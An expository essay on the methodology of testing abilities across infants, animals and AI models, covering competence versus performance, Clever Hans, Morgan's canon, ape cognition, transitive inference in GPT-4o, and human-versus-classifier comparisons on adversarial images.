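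In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon tested whether fifteen-month-old infants understand false beliefs, without using language. The infants watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box without the actor seeing. The infants looked longer if the actor reached for the box that now held the toy, as though they had expected her to reach for the other one. Scott and Baillargeon later argued from a series of such results that children under two can pass a false-belief test if it does not depend on complex language. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that, according to others, only tests that use language can establish that someone understands false beliefs.

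Children's success on the standard false-belief test is linked to their mastery of sentence forms such as "he thinks that...", and some studies suggest that learning these forms helps them pass. If so, children acquire the ability partly through language, and a test without language may measure something simpler. An infant could pass Onishi and Baillargeon's test by expecting people to reach for an object where they last saw it, without any notion of belief.

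### A formula for success on a test

In 1969 the developmental psychologists John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill put the difference between competence and performance into a formula. They were trying to explain why a child who seems to have acquired an ability still fails some tests of it. The chance that a particular child passes a particular test is:

P(pass) = Pₐ × P_b^(1 − k)

Pₐ is the probability that the child has the ability in working order. P_b depends on the test, and is the probability that a child who has the ability will apply it to the test and respond correctly. A demanding test has a low P_b. The exponent contains k, which runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how well the child copes with demands in general. The demands count in full when k is 0 and have no effect when k is 1, because the exponent is then zero and the second term equals 1.

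Suppose a search test has a P_b of 0.3 and a looking test of the same ability has a P_b of 0.9. Four imaginary children would then have these chances of passing:

| Child | Pₐ | k | Search test | Looking test | Demand gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who probably has the ability but copes badly with demands | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Ben, who copes better | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
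| Clara, who copes with everything | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| David, who probably lacks the ability | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Ben's result on the search test, for example, is 0.9 × 0.3^0.5, or 0.9 × 0.55, which gives 0.49.

Anna has the same 27% chance of passing the search test as David has of passing the looking test, so that pass rate alone does not show whether a child lacks the ability or the test is demanding. Giving each child both tests helps, because Anna does much better on the looking test than on the search test, while David improves much less. But the size of the gap between a child's chances on the two tests is also ambiguous. Clara has no gap because the demands do not affect her performance, while David has a fairly small one because he has little ability for the demands to mask.

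The example of Anna, Ben and Clara also shows why a test's demands can distort comparisons between groups. All three are equally likely to have the ability, but on the search test Clara looks more than three times as able as Anna. Hu and Frank predicted that demands would similarly penalise less capable language models more than capable ones, and their experiments supported this.

The formula has a serious omission. It puts the chance of passing at zero whenever Pₐ is zero, but a child who knows nothing can still guess. With two cupboards to choose from, Anna would know the answer 27% of the time and guess correctly on half of the remaining 73%, so she would pass about 64% of the time. A tester can correct for guessing fairly easily because the expected rate is known. It is much harder to correct for a child who consistently gets the right answer for a reason the tester has not thought of.

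### When an easier test produces false successes

Making a test easier can also make it easier to pass without the ability it is meant to measure. Lifting a cloth to get a toy is hard to do by accident, but infants look longer at things for many reasons, and *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the causes of longer looking as still hotly debated.

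Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) gave the drawbridge result this kind of scrutiny in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. They divided 36 infants into groups and showed each group a different event until the infants were bored: a full swing with no box, a swing that stopped at the box, or a full swing apparently through the box. Then they showed every infant all three events and a short swing with no box. This let them separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of familiarity. They concluded that the infants' looking times reflected how new or familiar each event was, not whether it was possible.

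The impossible event in the 1985 experiment used the familiar swing, so infants who still preferred what they knew would have looked longer at it. But infants in the 1985 control experiment had seen the same swing just as often and showed no lasting preference for it, a difference the familiarity explanation has to account for. The drawbridge result is best treated as contested, and the variety of later experiments gives more secure support for early object permanence than this one does.

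*Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured the widening of infants' pupils instead of how long they looked. The pupil responses showed expectations about hidden objects at eighteen months, but gave no sign of them at ten months. The older infants' results show that the method can detect such expectations. However, infants begin to search under cloths for hidden objects at about nine months, so it would be odd to conclude that ten-month-olds have no object permanence. They may have it but not use it spontaneously when they are only watching, in which case the pupil test is more demanding for them than it appears.

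An explanation for a failure needs testing as much as an explanation for a success. The Illinois researchers moved a Minnie Mouse doll behind a screen with a doorway, and the doll did not appear in the doorway. Three-month-old infants were surprised, but those aged three and a half months were not. The researchers decided that the older infants had worked out the trick, which used two dolls. They may be right. But if surprise counts as evidence of knowledge and lack of surprise as evidence of greater knowledge, no result could show that infants lack the knowledge. The explanation becomes useful once it makes a prediction, for example that the older infants will be surprised again if they first see that there is only one doll.

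The infant false-belief results have proved harder to repeat than those on hidden objects. In 2018 the journal *Cognitive Development* published a collection of attempts to repeat them with infants and toddlers, and many of the attempts failed. A failed attempt removes evidence that infants can understand false beliefs, but does not prove that they cannot. The claim then depends on whichever tests prove reliable.

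#### Helpers and hinderers

Mitchell uses another dispute to show how psychologists look for false successes. In a 2007 paper, J. Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants as young as six months prefer those who help others. The infants watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill but kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants were then offered both the triangle and the square, almost all reached for the helper. The researchers had already controlled for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement.

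In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed a detail that the controls had missed. When the circle reached the top of the hill, it bounced up and down. It never bounced in the scene with the hinderer. They rebuilt the puppet show and varied the bouncing:

| When the circle bounced | Which shape infants tended to choose |
|---|---|
| Only when helped | The helper |
| Only when hindered | The hinderer |
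| In both scenes | Neither (an even split) |

If infants were judging the shapes' behaviour towards the circle, they should have chosen the helper every time. Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments, which suggested that small differences in Scarf's puppet show might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to reach the top. Scarf's version may therefore have added a demand that hid the infants' ability.

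Both explanations were reasonable and had experimental support. In 2024 a group working across 37 laboratories published a repeat of the original study with many more infants and found no significant difference between choices of the helper and the hinderer. This is strong evidence against the reported preference, but weaker evidence that infants can't tell helping from hindering, since an infant might notice the difference and not care which shape she picks up.

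### A checklist of demands

A tester can find the demands in a test by listing everything a subject must do between seeing the materials and giving a scorable response, then crossing out the target ability. What remains usually includes the four demands below. For each one, the last column lists a possible control task that keeps the demand but removes the target ability. If the subject also fails the control, failure on the main test provides little evidence about the ability.

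| Demand | Example in children | Possible counterpart in a machine | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Taking "Where will Maxi look?" to mean "Where should he look?" | A base model continues the text instead of answering, or a model misreads a question about language | Ask about an obvious fact in the same wording |
| Memory | Comparing a cylinder with one that is no longer visible | The model loses a detail from early in a long prompt, or has no room to write down intermediate steps | Ask the subject to repeat the details it needs |
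| Inhibition | Pointing to where the chocolate really is | A familiar answer from the training text outweighs the correct one | Use the same materials with no tempting wrong answer |
| Producing a response | Lifting a cloth and then grasping a toy | The model gives the right content in a format the scoring program rejects, or picks a less probable wrong word | Ask for a known answer in the required form |

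The entries in the machine column are analogies, and each needs its own evidence. Hu and Frank say it is unclear how demands on memory, attention or inhibition arise in a language model's computation. A language model has no hand or mouth to control, so the reasons infants understand words before they can say them may not apply to it.

A process on this list is sometimes part of the ability being tested rather than auxiliary to it. In one of Hu and Frank's test problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Psychologists designed problems of this kind to measure whether people can override a tempting answer. A tester who tried to make the problem fairer by removing the tempting answer would no longer be measuring that ability.

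## Controls for false successes and false failures, as learned from animals

Most of the demands in that checklist cause false failures. But the best-known lesson in comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and cognition across species, comes from a false success by Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin.

### Clever Hans

By 1904 Hans seemed able to read, add, name the day of the week for a given date and recognise musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer by tapping a hoof. Mitchell recounts that Hans could perform even when von Osten was away, and that an official inquiry found his abilities genuine.

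In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test reading, for example, he showed Hans numbered cards that no person could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
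|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst mixed trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't, often repeating a problem immediately with the answer known. A tired or stubborn horse would have done badly on both kinds, so neither tiredness nor stubbornness explains why the horse did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

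Keeping the answers from everyone near Hans proved difficult. When Pfungst asked for the weekdays of 14 dates, Hans got four right, and his keeper, who was standing there, turned out to know those four. When the dates were more distant, neither of them got the weekday right.

Pfungst still had to find out how the answers reached Hans. Von Osten thought the horse could hear him silently thinking the question, but Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not think it. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders, posed a problem while standing beside him out of view, and then stepped forward into view and repeated it. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them could not explain the difference.

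In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeked, and he counted these separately. The separate count mattered a lot in a series with smaller blinders, where he was unsure about 39 of 108 trials and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as unseen. If Pfungst had done the same, Hans would have been right in more than half of the "unseen" trials, and nobody would have suspected that he needed to see the questioner.

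Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without realising it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he was asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst stayed bent forward until the count reached 14. A questioner could turn his back and still get correct answers, because Hans could see his head move, though retellings often say that Hans read faces.

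This explanation of Hans's false success is about as complete as one can be. It is weaker evidence about what a horse could learn with different training, because Hans had learned to tap until someone moved and so had never needed to count.

### Animals that memorised the answers

A false success can also occur without any cue from the experimenter. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with several animal experiments. In 1967, Farrer trained chimpanzees to look at a picture and then choose the matching one from a set. The chimpanzees were right more than 90% of the time, but control tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose when, instead of learning to match.

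The number of training examples can determine which method an animal uses. *Position* describes pigeons that memorised the answers when trained with 24 pictures, but switched to a general matching rule when the set grew to as many as 768. The task was otherwise the same. A tester who saw only the results with 24 pictures might have concluded that pigeons cannot learn the rule.

Removing one shortcut can create another. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge how many shapes a picture contained. A picture with more shapes usually has more ink, so they kept the total area constant. But that made each shape smaller when there were more of them, so a monkey could go by size instead. They eventually used seven sets of pictures, each of which ruled out a different way of succeeding without judging number.

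### Morgan's canon and its critics

Many psychologists reject claims like those made for Hans before anyone has run such controls. They cite a rule from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan told researchers never to attribute an animal's action to "a higher psychical faculty" if they could explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". His dog, for instance, could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what had worked, so it need not have understood latches.

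Morgan based this rule, which researchers call *Morgan's canon*, on evolution. An animal may belong to a species in which the higher faculty has not evolved, so anyone who claims that it has the faculty needs to give grounds. The 1903 edition adds that the canon permits the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty. Researchers often treat the canon as a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion, and it is often simplest to suppose that a dog thinks as we do.

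Philosophers have generally thought Morgan's argument for his canon fails. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend its logic, given two of Morgan's assumptions: that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. They do not try to defend the canon itself.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argues that researchers should abandon the canon. On one common reading, it requires them to explain an animal's behavior by lower mental processes whenever that explanation fits the data. Fitzpatrick objects that if a higher explanation fits equally well, the data give no reason to choose either. A rule designed to stop people overrating animals will also make them underrate animals, which is just as much an error.

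Simplicity does not justify Morgan's canon, because there are several kinds of simplicity. Fitzpatrick cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that when people and chimpanzees behave alike, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may require fewer evolutionary changes than two mechanisms that evolved separately. By that measure, attributing the higher faculty to the chimpanzee is simpler. Explaining the behavior by trial and error may also require more assumptions about the animal's past experience.

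On a milder reading, researchers need only withhold the higher explanation while a lower one remains available. Fitzpatrick objects that this still puts the burden of proof on one side. For decades, many psychologists explained all animal behaviour by conditioning without direct evidence that this was right. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where to find food by dancing, and throughout that time a sceptic could say that the bees were following a scent.

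Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with *evidentialism*, which says that researchers should endorse an explanation, whether higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. The evidence can include what they know about the species. Fitzpatrick agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thinking, but this is a reason to doubt one claim about flies, not to prefer lower explanations in general. The canon remains popular. In a survey of 210 researchers described in *The Hidden Side of Animal Cognition Research*, over 70% called it useful, though many added caveats.

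Evidentialism describes what Pfungst did better than Morgan's canon does. Hiding the sum from the questioners should have made no difference if Hans could add, but should have ruined his answers if he was following their movements. Pfungst could therefore test the two explanations without deciding which was simpler. With a neural network, it is often unclear which explanation counts as "lower". Storing thousands of sums is a cruder method than calculating them, but it may use far more of the network.

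### Dogs that followed the container

A false failure occurs when something in the task hides an ability. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of object permanence in dogs. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container out of the dog's sight, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. A dog that can keep track of the reward should search where the container went. Dogs often failed, and early studies concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later researchers found that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. In 2014, Müller, Riemer and colleagues reported that using a container lowered dogs' success even on visible displacement tasks, which do not require them to infer a hidden movement.

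Gagnon and Dore (1993), in *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems*, note that dogs in their 1992 experiments had solved invisible displacement problems, though with more errors than when they saw the toy being hidden. In 2004, Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues questioned such successes. In their experiments, dogs found the toy only if the empty container ended up beside the right hiding place, so the dogs may simply have been searching near the container.

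The container could therefore cause both errors, because it led dogs to the toy when it stood nearby and away from the toy when it stood elsewhere. More tests with the same container could not have settled whether dogs have object permanence. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) relies on several methods, including one based on violated expectations, like the looking tests for infants. This strengthens its case for object permanence in dogs, because an error caused by the container should not recur in a test without one.

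### Chimpanzees and what others can see

In *What Young Chimpanzees Know About Seeing* (1996), Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy tested whether chimpanzees understand that people need their eyes to see. The chimpanzees, which already knew how to beg for food with a gesture, had to choose between two people, only one of whom could see them. The other had, for example, a bucket over her head or a blindfold on. The chimpanzees begged from both about equally often, except when one person had her back turned, in which case they preferred the person facing them.

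Four years later, Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues published an experiment in which chimpanzees competed for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal, but the low-ranking one could see both and tended to go for the hidden piece. It had a short head start, so it had to choose before seeing which way its rival went. The preference disappeared with a transparent barrier, which rules out a simple liking for food near barriers.

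The experiments differ in several ways. In the later one, chimpanzees dealt with another chimpanzee, competed instead of asking for help and did not have to gesture. The two results suggest that chimpanzees had an ability that the begging test failed to detect, but they don't show which difference mattered. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli failed to replicate the later result in 2002. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues succeeded in 2007, and attributed the earlier failure to the pieces of food having been placed closer together.

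Sceptics also argued that the low-ranking animal might have learned to avoid any food that a dominant one had been facing, without understanding that the dominant could see it. Fitzpatrick says Povinelli and Vonk ask for data with only one possible interpretation, and calls this excessive because scientists can almost never rule out every alternative. It is more reasonable to ask for an experiment in which the two explanations predict different choices.

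### Apes and children under unequal conditions

Comparisons between apes and children raise a further problem, because the two groups have usually lived very differently before the test. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, argued in *What makes us human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007) that researchers could not attribute a difference in scores to species under these conditions. The children in these studies grew up in ordinary families and were tested by a member of their own species, often with a parent nearby, whereas the apes lived in captivity and were tested by a human, often across a barrier.

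Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied in 2008 that nobody had published a direct comparison of the cognitive abilities of captive and wild apes, so Boesch's claim that captivity had stunted the apes' abilities also lacked direct evidence. There was also evidence that captive apes do well on some tests. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and others had given a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much worse on social problems.

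This result is evidence against the idea that captivity or an unfamiliar experimenter lowers every score. It is less useful for interpreting the social tests, because the human experimenter is part of those tasks, and a child who follows a pointing finger has had two years of practice with people who point.

David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins made this objection in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2019). They argued that researchers had claimed human superiority after comparing Western children with apes that had little experience of Western ways of interacting, and had tested the two groups with different procedures. A 2010 study that Hopkins co-authored provided some evidence that upbringing matters. Apes raised with rich exposure to human communication understood people's informative gestures better than apes raised in standard laboratory conditions.

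The critics have the stronger argument about social tests. The usual comparison cannot separate the effects of upbringing from those of species, though the critics have not shown that apes raised like children would do as well as children. Judging captive apes against well-prepared children also comes close to anthropofabulation. The 2010 study suggests a practical remedy. When testers cannot give two species the same background, they can at least measure how much background matters by comparing members of one species with different backgrounds.

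### Nim Chimpsky

Some failures persist after researchers remove an obvious obstacle, as the chimpanzee Nim's did when he could sign instead of speak. Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University raised him among people in the 1970s and taught him about 125 signs. Nim produced thousands of sign combinations. Terrace at first saw grammar in them because some had a regular order, with "more" usually coming before the thing Nim wanted.

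Then the team saw on their videotapes that Nim had often copied signs his teacher had just made. As with Hans, the questioners had been supplying part of the answer. Unlike a child's sentences, Nim's combinations did not grow longer and more complex over time, and his longest ones were mostly repetition. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace and his colleagues concluded that Nim had not learned syntax.

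Nim, however, lacked some advantages that children have. He had about 60 teachers over the years, and many of his lessons took place in a small, bare room. His case also concerns producing sentences rather than understanding them. Kanzi, a bonobo, later carried out about 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl given similar requests. It is debatable how much grammar this requires, since often only one sensible action fits the words.

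### The same controls applied to machines

Voudouris and colleagues look for both errors in tests of machines. Their example of a false failure is arithmetic with large numbers, which a language model may read as tokens of up to three digits each. If it groups the digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 999999 becomes 999 and 999, so the tokens do not line up by place value, as digits do when a person adds on paper. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which does line up with 999 and 999. Voudouris and colleagues report that this change can greatly improve models' answers, which suggests that the models could do more arithmetic than their scores showed.

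Their example of a false success is the image classifier that adversarial images can fool. The comparison with Hans is imperfect because Hans took his cue from a person who already knew the answer, while a classifier that relies on texture uses information about the object itself. A closer parallel is a multiple-choice test in which the wording gives away the answer. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict the answers to benchmarks, the standard tests for language models.

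Rane and colleagues applied the methods of animal research to *transitive inference*, which means working out from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer systems have long overtaken, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave the model six statements linking seven items in a chain, then asked about every possible pair. They used animals in order of size, animals in the reverse of their true order, or random strings of characters, and worded the comparison as either "bigger than" or ">".

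The second experiment copied a standard procedure for testing animals. The model saw two unrelated words, chose one and was told whether it was correct. Seven words formed a hidden order, A to G, and the model practised only on neighbouring pairs, ten times each. It learned each pair within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on new pairs such as B and F. They avoided A and G because A had always been correct and G always wrong, so a model could have got pairs containing them right without any inference.

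| Items | How the model learned their order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in their true order of size | Statements | 97% |
| Random strings | Statements | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | Statements | 78% |
| Unrelated words | Feedback on its choices | 40% |

Guessing would give 50%. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences.

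The scores support a narrower conclusion. Random strings have no familiar order to remember, so 92% is fairly strong evidence that the model could draw the inference when the statements named a relation. The reversed animals also require inhibition, because the model has to set aside what it has learned about their sizes. In the feedback task, neither the words nor the feedback establishes that there is an order. Pairwise results may not form one. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. A model that treated each pair as a separate fact would learn the training pairs perfectly but have to guess on new pairs. Telling the model that the words have a single order, and changing nothing else, would show whether it was unable to make the inference or had not identified the task as requiring one.

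Most species tested on such tasks pass without instructions, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, an article by a researcher who works with pigeons. But researchers disagree about whether the animals reason. Some attribute the animals' success to conditioning, as Allen (2006) explains. For example, B might gain value from appearing alongside A, which is always rewarded, and the animal would then prefer B to D without reasoning.

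Animals also learn the pairs through long training, while GPT-4o had only the feedback in its prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-4o, whose weights were adjusted by training on neighbouring pairs. It then did better than chance on pairs at every distance and, like people, did best on pairs far apart in the order. GPT-4o's failure therefore does not reflect a limit on what this type of network can learn.

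### Controls to copy

A tester of machines can take most of these controls over directly:

- Keep the answer away from anything the model can read, including the wording of the question, the worked examples and any files an agent can open. If the questions come from a person during a conversation, that person should not know the answers.
- Give the test to a crude program that cannot have the ability, such as one that only counts words. If it scores well, a high score from the model means little.
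- Change the names, symbols and order of the items, and include items that the model cannot have memorised. Then check whether the new versions have introduced a shortcut of their own.
- When you suspect a cue, attach it to a wrong answer, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent forward past the correct number. If the model follows the cue, you have found at least part of the explanation.
- When a model fails, run a control task in the same format, like the visible version of the dogs' task.
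- Test the same ability in a second way that makes different demands, preferably changing one demand at a time so that you know which one mattered.
- Record unclear trials separately, for example when a model gives two answers or may have seen the question before. Report the score with and without them.
- Where people and the model cannot have the same instructions and practice, vary the condition on one side. If the model receives only a bare prompt, for instance, give some of the people the same bare prompt and measure how much their scores fall.

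## Three ways to make a comparison fair

Sometimes a tester knows which constraint is distorting a comparison but cannot remove it. People cannot take in a picture as exact pixel values, and an image classifier cannot give a label that is missing from its list. For such cases Firestone proposes three remedies:

- Give the machine the human limit, for example by passing its images through a model of the eye.
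- Give people the machine's limit, for example by making them choose from its list of labels.
- Where neither is possible or sensible, give each side a task suited to it.

When only humans or only machines have a particular limit, researchers can impose it on the other side as an experiment. If that side then behaves more like the first, the limit explains at least part of the difference. If nothing changes, the difference probably has another cause.

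Researchers can use separate tasks when identical conditions would not show what they want to learn. For example, researchers who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults. Giving the rats money would not show how they learn from rewards, because money does not reward them.

### Human limits for machines

The picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" is weaker evidence than it seems that people and networks see very differently, because the two receive different inputs. The network receives exact pixel values from a file, while a person looks at a screen with eyes that are sharp only at the centre of the visual field. Firestone notes that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any colour an ordinary screen displays. In those cases a person sees the original photograph, so her failure to notice the change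 is not evidence of how she recognises pandas.

Researchers can test this explanation by putting a model of the retina in front of the network and looking for changes to an image that still fool it. When Elsayed and colleagues did this, the changes that made the network label a cat as a dog also made the cat look doglike to people, at least at a brief glance.

Firestone suggests the same remedy for game-playing programs, whose strategies human experts sometimes find nonsensical. Such a program may always see the whole map and react faster than any person. If its play became more humanlike with a partial map and human reaction times, those advantages would explain some of the strangeness. This remedy can help explain why a program plays differently from people, but it is a poor guide to how well the program can play without those limits.

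### A machine's limits for people

*Fooling images* are patterns designed to make a classifier confidently label them as familiar objects. To most people they look like abstract designs or television static. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people who had to choose from the classifier's labels would give the same answers it did.

A total of 1,800 people took part in eight online experiments. In the first, each person saw 48 patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an influential early classifier. Each pattern appeared above two labels, the one AlexNet had given it and one taken at random from the other 47 patterns, and the person had to guess which was AlexNet's. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They tended to choose it for 45 of the 48 patterns.

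A random alternative can be easy to reject. For example, colour alone makes an orange-yellow blob look more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a version in which the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for the blob labelled "bagel". In two other versions, people chose from all 48 labels at once, guessing the machine's answer in one and answering the question "What is this?" in the other. The remaining experiments used other kinds of adversarial image. In every experiment, more than 80% of the participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance.

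Zhou and Firestone do not claim that people spontaneously recognised bagels in the blobs. They suggest that people and classifier alike were picking the best label available. Even a classifier's confidence is relative to its list. A typical classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores to percentages with a formula called *softmax*:

confidence in a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

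If there were only two labels, with scores of 3 and −2, the classifier would be 99.3% confident in the first. Scores of 13 and 8 would give the same figure. High confidence therefore means that one label scored much higher than the others, which can happen even if no label fits the picture well.

### How much people really agreed

The figure "more than 80% of participants" can overstate agreement because it counts people rather than answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that with 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person guessing blindly would match the machine once on average. Anyone who matched it twice therefore counted as agreeing, even if they disagreed on the other 46 patterns. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. By this method, about 45% of people guessing blindly would have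 counted as agreeing with the machine.

Dujmović and colleagues reanalyzed the data and calculated the average share of answers that matched the machine's. The table shows both measures and the number of people left after Zhou and Firestone excluded incomplete or careless responses.

| Images | Choice | People | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
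| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 161 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 images like television static | Which image fits a given label | 167 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
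| 22 photographs altered in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 objects with misleading surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels, people matched the machine about five times as often as expected by chance, but still disagreed with it nine times out of ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on at least half of the patterns.

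People agreed with the machine 74% of the time when choosing between two labels and 10% of the time when choosing among 48. If they had recognised what the machine had picked up in some patterns and guessed on the rest, these figures would mean that they recognised it in about 48% of the patterns with two labels but only about 8% with 48. The patterns were the same, so this account must be wrong. People could probably rule out labels that clearly did not fit but could not identify the machine's label among several plausible ones.

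Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, which AlexNet had labelled "volcano". One group of 100 people chose between "volcano" and three other things that might contain such a curve: a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten patterns, this group agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time on average, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who saw random alternatives, agreed 49.8% of the time.

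The choice of image mattered as much. The original researchers had made five patterns for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the named object. People agreed with the classifier well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the classifier was equally confident about both. Agreement was at chance when Dujmović and colleagues used static-like images of their own.

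They also tried 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled identically. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were similar-looking. The second result is partly due to the design, because the researchers based the similar-looking alternatives on what other people had said the patterns looked like. But every alternative was also on the networks' list of 1,000 labels, and the networks had ranked a different label first.

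The experiments are consistent with a modest form of Zhou and Firestone's claim. Some fooling images contain visible features of the object the machine names, and a fixed list of labels makes the machine's answers look stranger than they are. But if the list were the main cause of those answers, people given a similar list should mostly have chosen the same labels. The classifiers must also have used features that people could not see or did not find relevant.

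Zhou and Firestone attribute people's failure with images like the panda to the limits of eyesight. They may be right about such images, but Dujmović and colleagues note that other attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and anyone can see those changes.

Testers should report average agreement next to the chance rate and include alternatives that people find tempting. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, build on Firestone's principles and suggest listing what a task demands of people, such as memory and focus, and what advantages they bring, such as reading and experience of the world. The tester can then control some of these but cannot remove others. For example, a driver looking for pedestrians cannot forget what street signs mean, even if the program she is compared with has never learned to read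 them.

### A task suited to each side

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or reduced their resolution step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. They found that recognition failed suddenly. A tiny reduction could turn a patch that nearly everyone recognised into one that hardly anyone did.

The size of this drop is the *recognition gap*. If 90% of people recognise the smallest recognisable patch and 20% recognise the next one down, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models, which were tested on the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that the models lacked features and processes that people use and that are critical for recognition.

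People and machines saw the same patches, but people's responses had determined which patches were used. The two patches in each pair fell on either side of the point where people stopped recognising the object. A machine's recognition might drop just as suddenly at a different point, and this test would miss it.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeated the search with a machine instead of people. The machine was BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image from windows of 33 by 33 pixels and so can handle very small patches. At each step, the program cropped or blurred the image in several ways and kept the version the network recognised best. It stopped when the network's confidence in the right label fell below 50% for every new version. On Ullman and colleagues' own photographs, the average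 gap was 0.99.

This doesn't mean that the machine's drop is sharper than people's, because the two figures measure different things. The human figure is a difference between percentages of a group, whose members may lose the object at slightly different points, while the machine's is a difference in one network's confidence. But the result refutes the idea that only people show a sudden drop. Funke and colleagues also describe a study by Srivastava and colleagues that found the reverse of the original result. On patches selected for a machine, the network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one.

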